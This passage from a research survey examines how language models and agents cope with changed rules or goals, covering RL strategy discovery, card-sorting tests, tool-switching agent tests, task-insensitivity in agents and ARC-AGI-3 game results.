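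The outcome changed when the training games rarely showed the switch to the hammer. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions that followed two failures, RL taught it in 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, all 90 runs failed, and RL made the switch less likely than before. This agrees with *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), which argues that RL without outside exploration mainly changes the probabilities of answers the model already produces.

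But the failure did not reflect a fixed limit, because 15 of 20 runs in the failed condition learned the switch when given four or eight times as much training. A group of attempts can teach the switch only if at least one of them switches and wins, and the longer training produced enough of these groups. In the experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a run expected to produce about 35 such groups in total had an even chance of success, and a run expected to produce about 80 had a nine in ten chance. A finding that RL cannot discover this strategy may therefore mean only that the training was too short.

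Learning to switch tools also carried over from one rule to another. The puzzles included nine test rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools for none of the rules, and in 53 it learned to switch for all nine. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during RL, yet its probability of trying it rose by 93 percentage points after training. It had evidently learned to try the other tool whenever the usual one fails. However, all the puzzles had the same form and offered only two tools.

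A new strategy can also consist of familiar steps. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) trained models to simplify expressions with a known set of rules. RL first made the individual steps more reliable, then combined them into valid shortcuts. These shortcuts let the trained model solve held-out problems that the base model rarely solved, even with far more attempts. The paper repeated the result with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits, where some shortcuts also worked on a type of problem that had never required them in training.

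A teacher can supply the first successes instead. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, provides guidance on them, and then applies RL. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The new patterns came from the teacher, so the gain does not show that RL found them.

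### Shortcuts when the true rule is within reach

A model that can represent the right rule may still learn a different one that fits the same training data. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, using nested arithmetic that keeps only the last digit of each result. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares 4 to get 16, keeps the 6, and adds 1 to get 7.

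Two small models were trained on the same calculations. One had the complete written record in its context at every step. The other solved each subtask in a fresh context that contained only that subtask, then returned the answer. Both were nearly perfect on calculations no longer than those in training, but their results diverged on longer ones.

| Length relative to the training limit | Complete record | Isolated subtasks |
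|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The answer is a single digit, so the lowest scores are about what guessing would achieve. Yang and colleagues prove that a model with the complete record can imitate the isolated method with little increase in size, so it could have represented the true rule. Their explanation is that learning favours the simplest rule that fits the training data. A pattern elsewhere in the record may be a simpler rule than the calculation itself.

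They tested this by planting shortcuts in the training examples. In one set, a value from an inner subtask always equalled the final answer, but in the test it no longer did. The model with the complete record answered correctly 7.0% of the time and repeated the planted value 92.7% of the time. The model with isolated subtasks, which had no access to that value, was correct 87.3% of the time. Across six kinds of planted shortcut, the model with the complete record scored between 0.3% and 14.7%, and the model with isolated subtasks scored between 86.0% and 99.7%.

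Isolation removes the misleading cue without requiring the designer to identify it, unlike moving the coin in CoinRun's training levels. But someone still has to divide the task correctly, so that each subtask contains everything its answer depends on. If a rule or goal changes, every subtask it affects must receive that information. The mathematical guarantee also covers only subtasks that appeared in training, though their surroundings can be new.

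### Leaving out a whole kind of learning

In *Compiling Learning Problems into Adaptation Programs for Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked whether experience of fine-tuning a model helps to predict how best to fine-tune it for something else. Their study covered five "learning objectives": word meanings, facts, rules of behaviour, causes and effects, and procedures. For each new lesson, a separate statistical predictor selected whether to update the early, middle or late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, or all of them.

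The researchers scored each choice from 0 to 1 by averaging four results: whether the model learned the lesson, applied it to new cases, avoided applying it where it did not belong, and kept its other abilities. When the predictor had experience of all five kinds of learning, its choices scored 0.607 on new lessons, while always updating the same layers scored 0.569 and the best possible choices would have scored 0.618.

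Ramnauth and Scassellati then trained the predictor on four kinds of learning and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each kind in turn. Its average score fell to 0.533, below the 0.556 for a fixed policy, and it picked the best of the four options only 14% of the time, down from 77%. The 0.023 gap between the scores is small, and both measure the choice of layers rather than the language model's accuracy on a task. But the predictor's ranking of the options was almost unrelated to their actual order, so training on four kinds of learning helped little with the fifth.

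## Changes of rule or goal in the middle of a task, 2025 to 2026

When a rule changes without warning partway through a task, a long record of success favours the old answer. Psychologists have used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test since the 1940s to study how people cope with such changes.

The player sees four key cards, such as one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles, and has to match further cards to them. A card with three red circles could go with the triangle by colour, the crosses by number or the blue circles by shape. Only one attribute counts at a time. The tester says whether each match is right but never names the rule, and changes it without notice after a run of correct matches, often ten.

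If the rule changes from colour to number, the player's next match by colour is an unavoidable error. Continuing to match by colour after several such errors is perseveration. A good player tries number or shape instead, and picks the wrong one first about half the time. A good player therefore averages about one and a half errors per change, including one from following the old rule.

### Why the card-sorting results conflict

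Three papers from 2025 gave language models this test and reached very different conclusions. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) reported the least favourable results in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*. They tested six open models with 7 billion to 72 billion weights on 102 cards described in text. The models matched 27% to 44% of the cards correctly, compared with 70% to 80% for people in older studies. A player who ignored feedback and always sorted by colour would get about a third right. The models did not become more accurate or make fewer perseverative errors with more turns under the same rule. Half of the smaller Qwen2 model's answers were perseverative errors.

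Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) reported the opposite in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, and their experiment explains much of the conflict between the findings. They tested three commercial models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and presented the cards as text or as images. The table gives the average number of rules each model completed in 64 cards. A model completed a rule by making ten correct matches in a row.

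| Condition | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, answer only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Text, answer only | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Images, with reasoning | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Text, with reasoning | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

Thirty people completed an average of 4.73 rules. A player who waits for an error before switching cannot complete more than five, because a sixth would take 60 correct matches and at least five errors, which is more turns than the test allows. Claude reached this maximum, so its small lead over people means little.

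De Langis and colleagues required the models they tested to answer without reasoning. They argue that this makes the comparison with people fair, because people answer in about a second. But the models then have to work out the current rule and apply it while producing a single digit. The larger models that Hao and colleagues tested also failed under this restriction, so the low scores are weak evidence about what a model can do when it is allowed to reason.

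Hao and colleagues initially told the models that the rule would never combine two attributes. When they removed that sentence, Gemini's average fell from 4.8 rules to 2.6, while Claude's fell only from 5.0 to 4.7. Some of Gemini's apparent flexibility had therefore depended on the instruction, which left only three possible rules. The researchers also disguised the test as a classification of alien planetary systems and got similar results, so the models were not simply recalling the familiar cards, although they may still have recognised the logic of the test.

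*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 120 people on a matching task. The rule changed after eight correct matches in a row, and each prompt listed the model's earlier choices and their outcomes. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more correct matches than people did, and DeepSeek-R1 made about as many. "Near-optimal" in the title is relative to a simple benchmark strategy, which is to keep matching by the same attribute after a success and switch after an error.

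The four models that beat people made more perseverative errors than other errors, whereas people did the reverse. Li and colleagues treat this as a sign of non-human learning. However, any efficient player would show the same pattern, since each change makes one error under the old rule unavoidable, and finding the new rule adds only about half an error on average. People's extra errors were mostly non-perseverative, such as slips. A high proportion of perseverative errors suggests rigidity only if their number is also high.

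*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) made the test harder by adding the card's background colour as a fourth possible rule. The player completes a rule by making five correct matches in a row, and the score for that rule is 5 divided by the number of cards used. One error followed by five correct matches scores 5/6, or about 0.83. An unfinished rule scores zero, and the final score is the average over eight rules.

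| Player | Cards as text | Cards as images |
|---|---|---|
| People, with past moves in view | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| GPT-5 | 0.815 | 0.794 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.776 | 0.806 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.825 | 0.077 |
| o4-mini | 0.792 | 0.277 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.233 | 0.071 |

The scores suggest that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had roughly reached human level, though only 11 people took part. Seven of the ten models tested scored at least 0.75 on text. Grok 4.1 Fast matched people on text but scored far lower on images, so it had trouble using what the picture showed rather than switching rules. Most of the weaker models' errors on images came after they had found the right rule, when they stopped following it or returned to one that the feedback had already ruled out.

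The prompt in this test included much of the strategy, namely that an error might mean the rule had changed and that the models should keep using an attribute for as long as it worked. An agent doing ordinary office work gets no warning that a rule might change.

### Tools that stop working

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted the card test to that kind of work. The agents ran in a harness, the software that passes a model its instructions and tool results and carries out its actions. On each of 90 turns, a user asked for help with a meeting, such as finding 75 minutes on Tuesday morning for two colleagues and drafting an email. The agent had 15 tools for looking up a time, in three groups of five. The tools had different names but did the same job, and only one group worked at a time. The others returned only a failure message.

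Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. After turn 40, Ye saved the session and continued it in three ways: group A worked again, group B went on working, or group C worked for the first time. After turn 65, Ye split each of these sessions into three in the same way. The unchanged branch was the control. All three branches started from the same saved session, so a consistent difference between them must come from the change. Ye ran the whole procedure 16 times with each model.

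Ye calculates the main measure, set-shifting accuracy, by taking the share of look-up calls that went to the working group after each scheduled change and multiplying those shares together. An agent that makes half its calls to the working group after the first change and half after the second scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A third change at the same rate would lower the score to 0.125. An agent that always calls the working group plus one other would score poorly even if it found a meeting time on every turn, so Ye also reports completion. This is the proportion of turns on which the agent called at least one working tool, used the supporting tools it needed and avoided forbidden actions, such as sending the email unasked.

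The table compares the control with the branch in which group C took over after turn 40.

| Model | Accuracy, no change | Accuracy, change to C | Turns completed after change to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.82 | 0.38 | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.64 | 0.15 | 39% |

GPT-5.5 completed the most turns but had the second-lowest accuracy. After the change, it called all three groups on about half of its turns. It also spread its calls in the control, where nothing changed. Only 52% of those calls went to group B, which had been working since turn 16.

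DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to stay with one group of tools. In one run, it used group A from the start and kept using it after the change to B and then to C. At turn 41, it tried two of group A's tools, noted that they had failed, took a time from a supporting tool for comparing time zones, and drafted the email anyway. It continued in much the same way for the next 25 turns without trying another group.

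An agent can persevere with an old rule only if it had adopted that rule. Ye counted a run as having adopted group B if at least 80% of its calls on turns 36 to 40 went to that group. DeepSeek had adopted B in 12 of its 16 runs, and in those runs, whenever it missed group C, it went back to B. The card test was designed to detect this error. MiMo had adopted B in only 2 of 16 runs, so its main problem was failing to settle on a working group at all, which the accuracy score does not distinguish from going back to an old one.

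### Failure or sensible hedging

An agent that calls several tools at once can compare their answers, which helps if tools are sometimes wrong, and if one breaks down, another is already running. Ye accepts that the best behaviour depends on how reliable the tools are, how long extra calls take, and how much of the usage limits they use up.

In this test, though, GPT-5.5 mostly didn't need the insurance of additional calls. A broken tool reported its failure at once, the agent could try another group on the same turn, and a working group kept working until the next scheduled change. An agent that stayed with one group until it failed could have completed every turn with only a few extra calls after each change. GPT-5.5 also missed group C altogether on 13% of turns after the change, and on 31% when C first came into use after turn 65, following a return to A. Those misses are failures to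 adapt, but they account for only part of its low score.

The score also doesn't depend on the order of the calls. An agent that finds a time with group C and then double-checks with the broken groups, A and B, gets the same score as one that tries A and B first on every turn. The first agent would be overcautious, while the second would still be following an outdated routine.

How an agent spreads its calls depends heavily on how the tools are described. In a separate experiment with four groups of monitoring tools, Ye described the groups either as rival providers of the same information or as sources of different information. GPT-5.5 called about two groups per turn under the first description and all four under the second. In the second description, Ye wrote that the agent needed all four groups to see the whole picture, so GPT-5.5 was following the description when it called them all,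 but its accuracy was zero.

Ye then added an instruction to the original test telling the agent to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded, switch groups as soon as that tool failed, and avoid mixing groups in one turn.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy with the instruction | Turns that missed a never-used group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% → 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% → 0% |
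| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% → 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% → 52% |

Much of GPT-5.5's gain must come from the ban on mixing groups, because obeying it directly raises the accuracy score. The last column is better evidence of adaptation. Both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could follow a switching strategy but had not consistently adopted one on their own. The two weakest models barely improved, so having the strategy was not enough for them. With only four models, it is hard to tell whether general ability or something else about their training explains the difference.

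Clearer failure messages did not have the same effect. In a small rerun, the broken tools returned a message saying they were temporarily unavailable, which should have made the change easier to notice. GPT-5.5's accuracy went from 0.06 to 0.05 and DeepSeek's from 0.36 to 0.34. The agents had evidence that a tool was broken but did not change their routine in response.

Claude Opus 4.8 hedged more selectively. In six runs, it completed 99% of turns after the change to group C, although it sent only 34% of its calls there. When group A came back into use, it sent 97% of its calls to A. It apparently hedged more with C because, unlike A, that group was unfamiliar.

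### When the task itself is replaced

The card test and the tool test changed the rule but kept the same goal. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) changed the goal in three simulated settings: household chores in ALFWorld, school science experiments in ScienceWorld and online shopping in WebShop.

The researchers took recordings of agents at work and stopped each one partway through. They kept the history and the current situation but replaced the stated task with one for which the next recorded action would be wrong. If the recorded agent was about to select a blue product, for instance, the new task might ask for a red one. A model that still selects blue is repeating an action suited to the old goal. The measure, source-action persistence, is

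persistence = responses that repeat the recorded action ÷ all responses

There were 458 such cases, with five responses to each. Liu and colleagues tested seven open models, with 3 billion to 32 billion weights, at several points during 800 steps of SFT on recordings from each setting. The table shows three of the models.

| Model | ALFWorld, step 20 → 800 | ScienceWorld, step 20 → 800 | WebShop, step 20 → 800 |
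|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% → 14.3% | 1.6% → 6.6% | 5.5% → 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.1% → 42.9% | 1.8% → 16.3% | 3.4% → 19.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% → 55.0% | 8.6% → 33.1% | 1.9% → 22.9% |

Persistence was usually even lower before training, but the measure counts badly formatted answers as non-matches, so some of the early increase may only reflect the models learning the format. Step 20 is therefore a safer starting point, and from there to step 800, persistence rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and setting.

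Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned to predict the next action from the situation alone. If an agent has picked up a book and walked to a shelf, it will probably put the book on the shelf, and a model can predict this without reading the task. As in goal misgeneralisation, checking the task and continuing the sequence give the same answer in training. The task varied between recordings, unlike the fixed card values in the 2025 card game. Varying the instructions is therefore not enough to make a model use them when the rest of the input reveals the answer.

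Training Qwen3-8B on examples that restated the task before each action did not stop persistence from rising. In one case the model correctly wrote that it had to put two cellphones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. RL had a similar effect to SFT. After 200 steps, Qwen3-4B's persistence had risen from 1.4% to 12.6% in ALFWorld and from 10.0% to 34.8% in WebShop.

The prompt presents the new task as if it had applied from the beginning, without explaining why the model's history does not fit, so the test is not quite a change of goal in mid-task. The test also covers only the next action, and an agent that puts a phone in the wrong place may still correct the mistake later.

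Liu and colleagues did not run the replacement test on any leading commercial model. They did give GPT-5.6-Sol a different test, in which they replaced the task with the string "xxxx" and invited the model to ask questions. It acted without asking in 81% of responses in ALFWorld, 37% in ScienceWorld and 95% in WebShop. Acting without asking was not necessarily a mistake, because the history came from an agent that knew the task, and continuing its work can be a reasonable guess.

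A further experiment gives stronger evidence, because the agents started with an incomplete or contradictory task description. In ScienceWorld, for example, the description might leave out which box an object belonged in. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 84% of episodes with the full description but 52% with the faulty one, although it could have asked for the missing information. It never asked in 59 of the 62 episodes where it succeeded with the full description and failed with the faulty one.

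### Making the task matter in training

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose, Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood (TPNLL), penalises a model for becoming indifferent to the task. It relies on a prediction cost, which is higher the less probable the model finds a recorded response. For each training example, the method calculates this cost twice, once with the original task and once with a similar but different task in its place. Dividing the second cost by the first gives a ratio, ρ. A high ratio means that the model finds the response much less likely when the task is wrong. The training objective is then

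loss = ordinary SFT loss + 0.3 × max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

where ρ₀ is the ratio for the same example before training and the penalty is averaged over each batch. Suppose the costs start at 2.0 for the original task and 2.4 for the other one, so that ρ₀ is 1.2. If training lowers both costs to 0.5, the model predicts the response equally well whichever task it reads. The ratio has fallen to 1, and the penalty is 0.3 × log 1.2, or about 0.05. If the costs fall to 0.5 and 0.6 instead, the ratio is still 1.2 and there is no penalty.

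Compared with ordinary SFT, this method raised average success on task types held out of training from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B, and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Useful replacement tasks look like the original but require different actions. When the researchers picked replacements at random, success stayed close to that of ordinary SFT, possibly because a response about a book is already improbable when the task concerns something unrelated.

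Liu and colleagues also adapted the idea to RL by making some of the model's unsuccessful responses less probable under a similar task as well as under the original one. Qwen3-4B's success on held-out tasks rose from 46.7% to 59.4% in ALFWorld and by about four points in the other two settings. The effect on persistence was smaller. In WebShop, the model still repeated the outdated action in 28.4% of responses, compared with 34.8% after ordinary RL and 10.0% before any training.

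## The first failures in games with no stated rules or goal, March to May 2026

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a few controls, and has to find out by playing both how the game works and how to win. An agent whose tools stop working also has to find a new rule, but it already knows its goal, such as finding a meeting time for the user.

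The games continue a series that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. He proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, not by how well it performs tasks it has practised.

### New rules for a fixed goal

In the 2019 version, now called ARC-AGI-1, each task usually shows three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. In one task, the rule draws light-blue diamonds symmetrically around red line segments. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells. The solver gets two attempts, and every cell of an answer must be right.

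ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, which have several steps or vary with context. People need about 30 seconds for a task from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's design report for the new games.

Each ARC-AGI-1 task has its own rule, but the goal is always to produce the right grid. Even so, progress was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the top entry scored 53.5% by training on the examples in each new task at test time.

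The 2025 competition used ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered and that the best, NVARC, scored 24.03%. NVARC also used test-time training and many machine-made practice tasks. Commercial models were not bound by the competition's tight computing limits. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) records that by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues suspect that ARC material in its training data helped.

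### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 contains 135 hand-made games. Anyone can play 25 of them, and the foundation keeps the other 110 private for testing. On each turn the player sees a frame, a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours, and takes one action. The controls vary between games but include at most five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help.

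*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) breaks each game's transition function into mechanics, each pairing a condition with a change. In the game bp35, for instance, clicking a green support removes it. The winning condition is also a mechanic, and its effect is to end the level. A player therefore has to discover the goal the same way as the rules, but with much less feedback, because an unsuccessful player never sees the winning condition take effect.

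Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels change the layout and add new mechanics while keeping the old ones. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes this progression in a preview version of the game ls20. On level 1, the player moves to an object that changes the shape of a key, and the right shape opens the exit. Level 2 adds items that restore the player's remaining steps, and level 3 gives the key a colour as well as a shape. By level 8, the player can see only part of the board.

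On each level, the player has to apply rules learned earlier to a new target. This is a milder change of goal than switching from winning at poker to losing, since in ls20 the player always needs a key that fits the exit. The difficulty is that the player isn't told this. The models' prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and then explains only how to reply.

The designers also removed cultural clues to the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real things or conventions such as green for "go". They rely on knowledge that people acquire in early childhood, such as that objects persist and collide, that things fall, and that some things pursue their own aims. The foundation accepted a game only if at least two of about ten people completed it the first time they played it.

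To check that the games differed from one another, the designers asked whether a single program could solve two of them. If separate programs for the two games have lengths A and B, and a joint program has length J, the games were probably too similar when

J ≤ ½ (A + B)

As stated, this test is lenient because it rules out near-duplicates but lets games share many mechanics. Suppose two games each need 300 lines of code and share 250 of those lines. A joint program needs 350 lines, which is more than half of the combined 600, so the pair passes. The pair would fail if one 300-line program solved both games, as it might if they were the same game in different colours. The designers also tried to avoid resemblances to existing video games and gave the private games few mechanics in common with the public ones.

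### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 scores how few actions a player needs. If the baseline human completes a level in h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, then

level score = min(1, h/a)²

On a level that takes the human 20 actions and the agent 40, the agent scores (20/40)² = 0.25, or 25%. Without the square it would get 50%. An unfinished level scores zero. Reasoning and tool calls that don't affect the game don't lower the score.

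The score for a game is an average of its level scores, with each level weighted by its number. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21, so a 25% score on level 1 adds 1.2 percentage points to the total and the same score on level 6 adds 7.1. The human baseline was originally the second-lowest number of actions among the people tested. In April 2026 the foundation changed it to the median and raised the cap on a level's score to 115%, as it explains in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

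Counting actions penalises blind search, which had worked better than language models in a preview of the games in 2025. Rudakov and colleagues compared several agents on three private games, with 4,000 actions allowed in each. An agent built on GPT-4.1 completed five levels, one that acted at random completed six, and their own program completed ten. Their program kept a map of every state it had reached and went to the nearest action it had not yet tried, without learning anything about the rules.

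The first scores on the full benchmark were all below 1%. At release, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%, GPT-5.4 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 0.25% and Grok 4.20 0%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, then scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The Decoder reported that a later Claude model, Opus 5, reached 30.2%.

These early scores show that the models performed far below humans, but they don't show what the models did in the games. The foundation tested them on 55 private games. If each game had six levels, an agent would score 0.43% by completing only the first level of five games at the baseline human's pace. At that pace, Opus 4.7's 0.18% would correspond to completing the first level of about two games. But the foundation lets an agent continue until it has used five times as many actions as a human, and completing a level at that limit still earns 4% of the credit for that level. Opus could also have scored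 0.18% by completing the first level of nearly every game as slowly as the limit allowed.

### Knowing what a key does

For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, ARC Prize staff studied recordings of 160 runs by the two models on the public games. They wrote out a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's reasoning was not visible in the standard test, so they took its explanations from separate runs that encouraged it to describe its thinking. They identified three common failures and named the most common, but gave no counts.

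The most common failure was identifying what an action did without forming a general rule to guide play. In the game cd82, the player must turn a container the right way and then dip it in paint to reproduce a picture shown in the top-left corner. By its fourth action, Opus 4.7 had identified a key that rotated the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key applying the paint. It never combined the two actions to copy the picture, and it scored 0%.

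Opus also scored 0% in cn04, where the player fits shapes together. By action 23 it had found the right kind of move, rotating a shape and then placing it. But it tried to make whole shapes overlap, and by action 60 it was treating irrelevant changes in the top row of the screen as progress.

In both games, Opus had learned true rules but had not identified the goal. The orchard robot would be in a similar position if it had accurate successor features but no weights for red and green apples. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) also distinguishes reproducing how a game responds to actions from identifying its objective.

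Opus may never have identified the right goal, so its failure does not show that it was unable to apply a known rule to a new goal. Stating the goal of cd82 in the prompt would help to separate these explanations. If Opus then copied the picture, its problem had been finding the goal. If it still failed, the problem lay in planning with the rules it had learned.

### Mistaking ls20 for Breakout

A player who doesn't know the goal may assume it is the same as in a game that looks similar. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In cd82, it tried theories based on falling sand and on Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading one colour across a board. The two models also compared the games to Tetris, Frogger, Pong, Sokoban and CoinRun.

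The Breakout theory was wrong about both the goal and the rules. Nothing in ls20 rewards hitting bricks, so testing the theory brought GPT-5.5 no closer to matching the key to the exit, and it scored 0%. A model that adds in base 10 when told to use base 9 makes a related mistake, but its prompt states the correct base. In ls20, GPT-5.5 could learn that its theory was wrong only from how the game responded.

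Players can draw on familiar games and still succeed. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played the public games. Players made analogies to things outside the game in 37 of 144 successful runs. One player of bp35 took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when it didn't work. A player who brings knowledge into an unfamiliar game therefore has to separate the parts that fit, such as the idea that walls block movement, from the parts that don't.

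A player that drops a wrong theory can still fail if it never settles on a better one. In ar25, where pieces move in mirror image, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but went on to consider theories based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In ka59, it correctly identified two target outlines and a second character it could switch to, but did not turn this into a plan.

Opus 4.7 tended to make the opposite mistake from GPT-5.5. It settled on a theory quickly and acted on it with confidence, even when it was false. ARC Prize describes this as compressing observations in the wrong way, and GPT-5.5's difficulty as failing to compress them at all. When the next level began, GPT-5.5 often had no settled rule to apply, and Opus 4.7 kept using its theory whether or not it was true.

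### Winning for the wrong reason

Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while mistakenly believing that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this mistake. On level 2, the player has to push shapes into matching outlines. Opus carried its mistake about clicking into this level, decided that it had to click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

Opus scored 2.04% on the game. The game has seven levels, so the weights add up to 28, and Opus must have scored about 57% on the first level alone. That puts the human baseline at about 28 actions. Opus therefore won the level fairly efficiently, in 37 actions, and no one could have detected its misunderstanding from the level score.

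Opus's false theory led to the same result as the true one on level 1 but not on level 2, much as the CoinRun agent's mistake showed only when the coin was moved. Unlike that agent, Opus formed its mistaken idea during the game and not in training, so it could in principle have corrected the idea as soon as the evidence contradicted it. People can get stuck at the same point. In the foundation's tests, two of the seven people who completed level 1 of ka59 completed no further levels.

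A player can even win a first level by luck. Random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. A player that wants to apply its rules to later levels therefore needs to know why it won. It can find out by trying an action for which competing explanations predict different results. In ka59, for example, clicking on an empty cell might have shown whether a click really moved the character.

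Under the scoring rules, spending extra actions on such checks early in a game lowers the score only a little. If Opus had used twice as many actions on level 1, its score for ka59 would have fallen from 2.04% to 0.51%. Completing level 2 at the baseline human's pace would have added 7.1 percentage points. These figures do not show whether models would make good use of such checks. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that the 160 runs did not compare ways of recording or checking theories, so they do not show that writing down an explicit theory and testing it would prevent these failures.

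ARC Prize puts Opus's run on ar25 in the same category, although Opus's theory of level 1 was correct. Although Opus recognised the mirrored movement by its fourth action, its score of 0.15% for this eight-level game implies that it took more than four times as many actions as the baseline human to complete the level. On level 2 it discovered, by action 227, that it could also move the mirror line. It then invented rules about punching holes and needing a flip, and made no further progress.

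In ka59, Opus had carried a false rule into a new level. In ar25, it learned two true rules but then got confused by others it had invented, which suggests that continuing to use a correct theory can be as hard as finding it. OpenAI later noted that the test software discarded the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, which may have contributed to the failure. By action 227, Opus may no longer have had a record of how it won level 1.

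## How models came to solve games with no stated goal, July to December 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but in July 2026 it scored only 7.8% on the private ARC-AGI-3 games. This was still a large gain over GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%, according to *Results*, ARC Prize's running table of scores. The model could usually infer a hidden rule from given examples, but it struggled when it also had to find the goal and remember what it had learned on earlier levels.

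### Keeping the model's reasoning between moves

On 29 July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the low score to the foundation's harness. GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning before each reply, but the harness discarded it after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes on them. If it worked out on move 12 that a key rotated a container, and planned to turn the container towards the paint, on move 13 it would see the key press but not the plan behind it.

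The harness made the problem worse by deleting the oldest messages once the total exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, at most 42 frames fit within that limit. If each move returned one frame, then after 100 moves the model's context would no longer include the first half of the game.

OpenAI changed both settings. With retained reasoning, the model's private reasoning stays in the conversation, so the plan from move 12 is still there on move 13. When the conversation grows too long, compaction summarizes it instead of deleting parts of it, and the model continues from the summary. The summary can keep the fact that a key rotates the container while dropping the frames that showed this.

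GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the 25 public games with both settings on, up from 13.3%. It also produced a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to interpret the game again before every move. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. The 25-point gain combines the effects of both settings, so it does not show how much each contributed.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier, but the two scores do not show which model was better. Opus 5's score is from the private games, and GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games than on the private ones even with the original harness.

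### Harnesses built for the games

According to The Decoder, Chollet replied that OpenAI's settings were acceptable because they are available to every customer and were not designed for ARC-AGI-3. He ruled out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. Other developers built specialised harnesses anyway and tested them on the public games, for which the foundation lists community results separately.

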